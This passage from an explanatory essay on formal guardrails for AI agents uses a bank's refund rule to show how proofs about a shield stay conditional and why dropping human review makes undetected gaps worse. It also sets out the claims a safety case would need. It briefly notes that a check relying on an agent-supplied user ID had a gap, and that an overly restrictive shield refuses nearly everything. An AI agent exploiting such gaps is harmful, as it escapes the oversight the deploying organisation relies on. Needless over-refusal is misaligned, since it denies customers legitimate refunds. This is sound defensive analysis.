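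Hong and colleagues instead hold that a guardrail can't provide guarantees if a language model generates or executes it. This is convincing for execution, since a model that judges each call can make a new mistake on any of them. The argument is weaker for generation, because people can review a formula before it is used, and the shield then applies it the same way on every call, whoever wrote it. A model's formula may be more likely to be wrong than an expert's, but that is a difference in p_B. Handwritten checks can have gaps too, as the airline check did when it relied on a user ID supplied by the agent.

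Palumbo and colleagues guarantee only that FORGE enforces the policy it receives. They assume that this policy represents what the user intends, and they state that a translation by a language model carries no formal guarantee. *Neuro-Formal Verification* also limits its claim, calling its method "formal program reasoning" instead of end-to-end verification. Stating these limits seems the most defensible position, because the bank then knows which assumptions it still has to check.

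### False confidence

A conditional guarantee can do harm if people forget the condition. Suppose that before the bank installed its shield, staff reviewed every large refund and caught 90% of the unapproved ones. Once the bank has a proof for the formula, a manager may decide the review is a waste of money. The table shows the number of bad sessions per 10,000, using the same 1 in 100 and 5% as before and assuming the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the formula's.

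| Controls | Average | If the formula is right | If the formula is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review only | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Shield only | Up to 5 | 0 | Up to 100 |
| Shield and review | Up to 0.5 | 0 | Up to 10 |

Replacing the review with the shield at least halves the average but makes the bad case up to ten times worse. The bank may not notice when it is in the bad case, since most permissive errors look like ordinary business. Still reviewing even a sample of refunds would limit how long a gap could last.

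A restrictive formula has drawbacks too. Littlewood and Rushby count unnecessary shutdowns separately from failures to shut down, and weigh each by its consequences. A bank could do the same with wrongly blocked refunds, so that a shield that refuses nearly everything can't be justified as "safe".

### What a safety case should claim

A safety case, also called an assurance case, justifies claims about a system with an argument from evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, recommend that each step of the argument be deductive, so that the conclusion must be true if the claims supporting it are. Any doubt is then about a particular claim, and someone can look for more evidence for it. For R2, the bank would need four claims.

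| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every refund passes through the shield | A search for every route to the payment system, including code the agent can run | Another tool that returns money to customers |
| The propositions match real refunds and approvals | Tests against the live refund tool and approvals database | An approval recorded against the wrong charge |
| The shield permits no call that breaks the formula | The proof | A fault in the proof tool |
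| The formula implies R2 as the owner understands it | The owner's verdicts on test traces, and an independent translation | A trace that the formula accepts and the owner rejects |

If all four claims are true, no refund can break R2. Only the claim about the shield's verdicts rests on a proof. The others rest on evidence that can be strong without being conclusive, and the bank should record how much doubt it has about each.

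The safety case should also list the rules it doesn't cover, which include R5, R6 and the part of R4 about typed replies. The bank can defend the claim "The shield blocks every refund request above $500 unless the approvals database shows a supervisor's approval of that charge," but not "Our agent provably complies with our policy," which would be false. A customer or regulator who reads the first claim can see what it leaves out.

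If somebody later finds a gap in the formula, the bank can't keep its old estimate of 5% after fixing it. Littlewood and Rushby hold that a single failure during final testing disproves the claim that a channel is perfect, and that a new channel must then replace it. The corrected formula is also new, and the gap is evidence that the bank's translation and testing let mistakes through. The bank should review the other rules that went through the same process before relying on any of them again.
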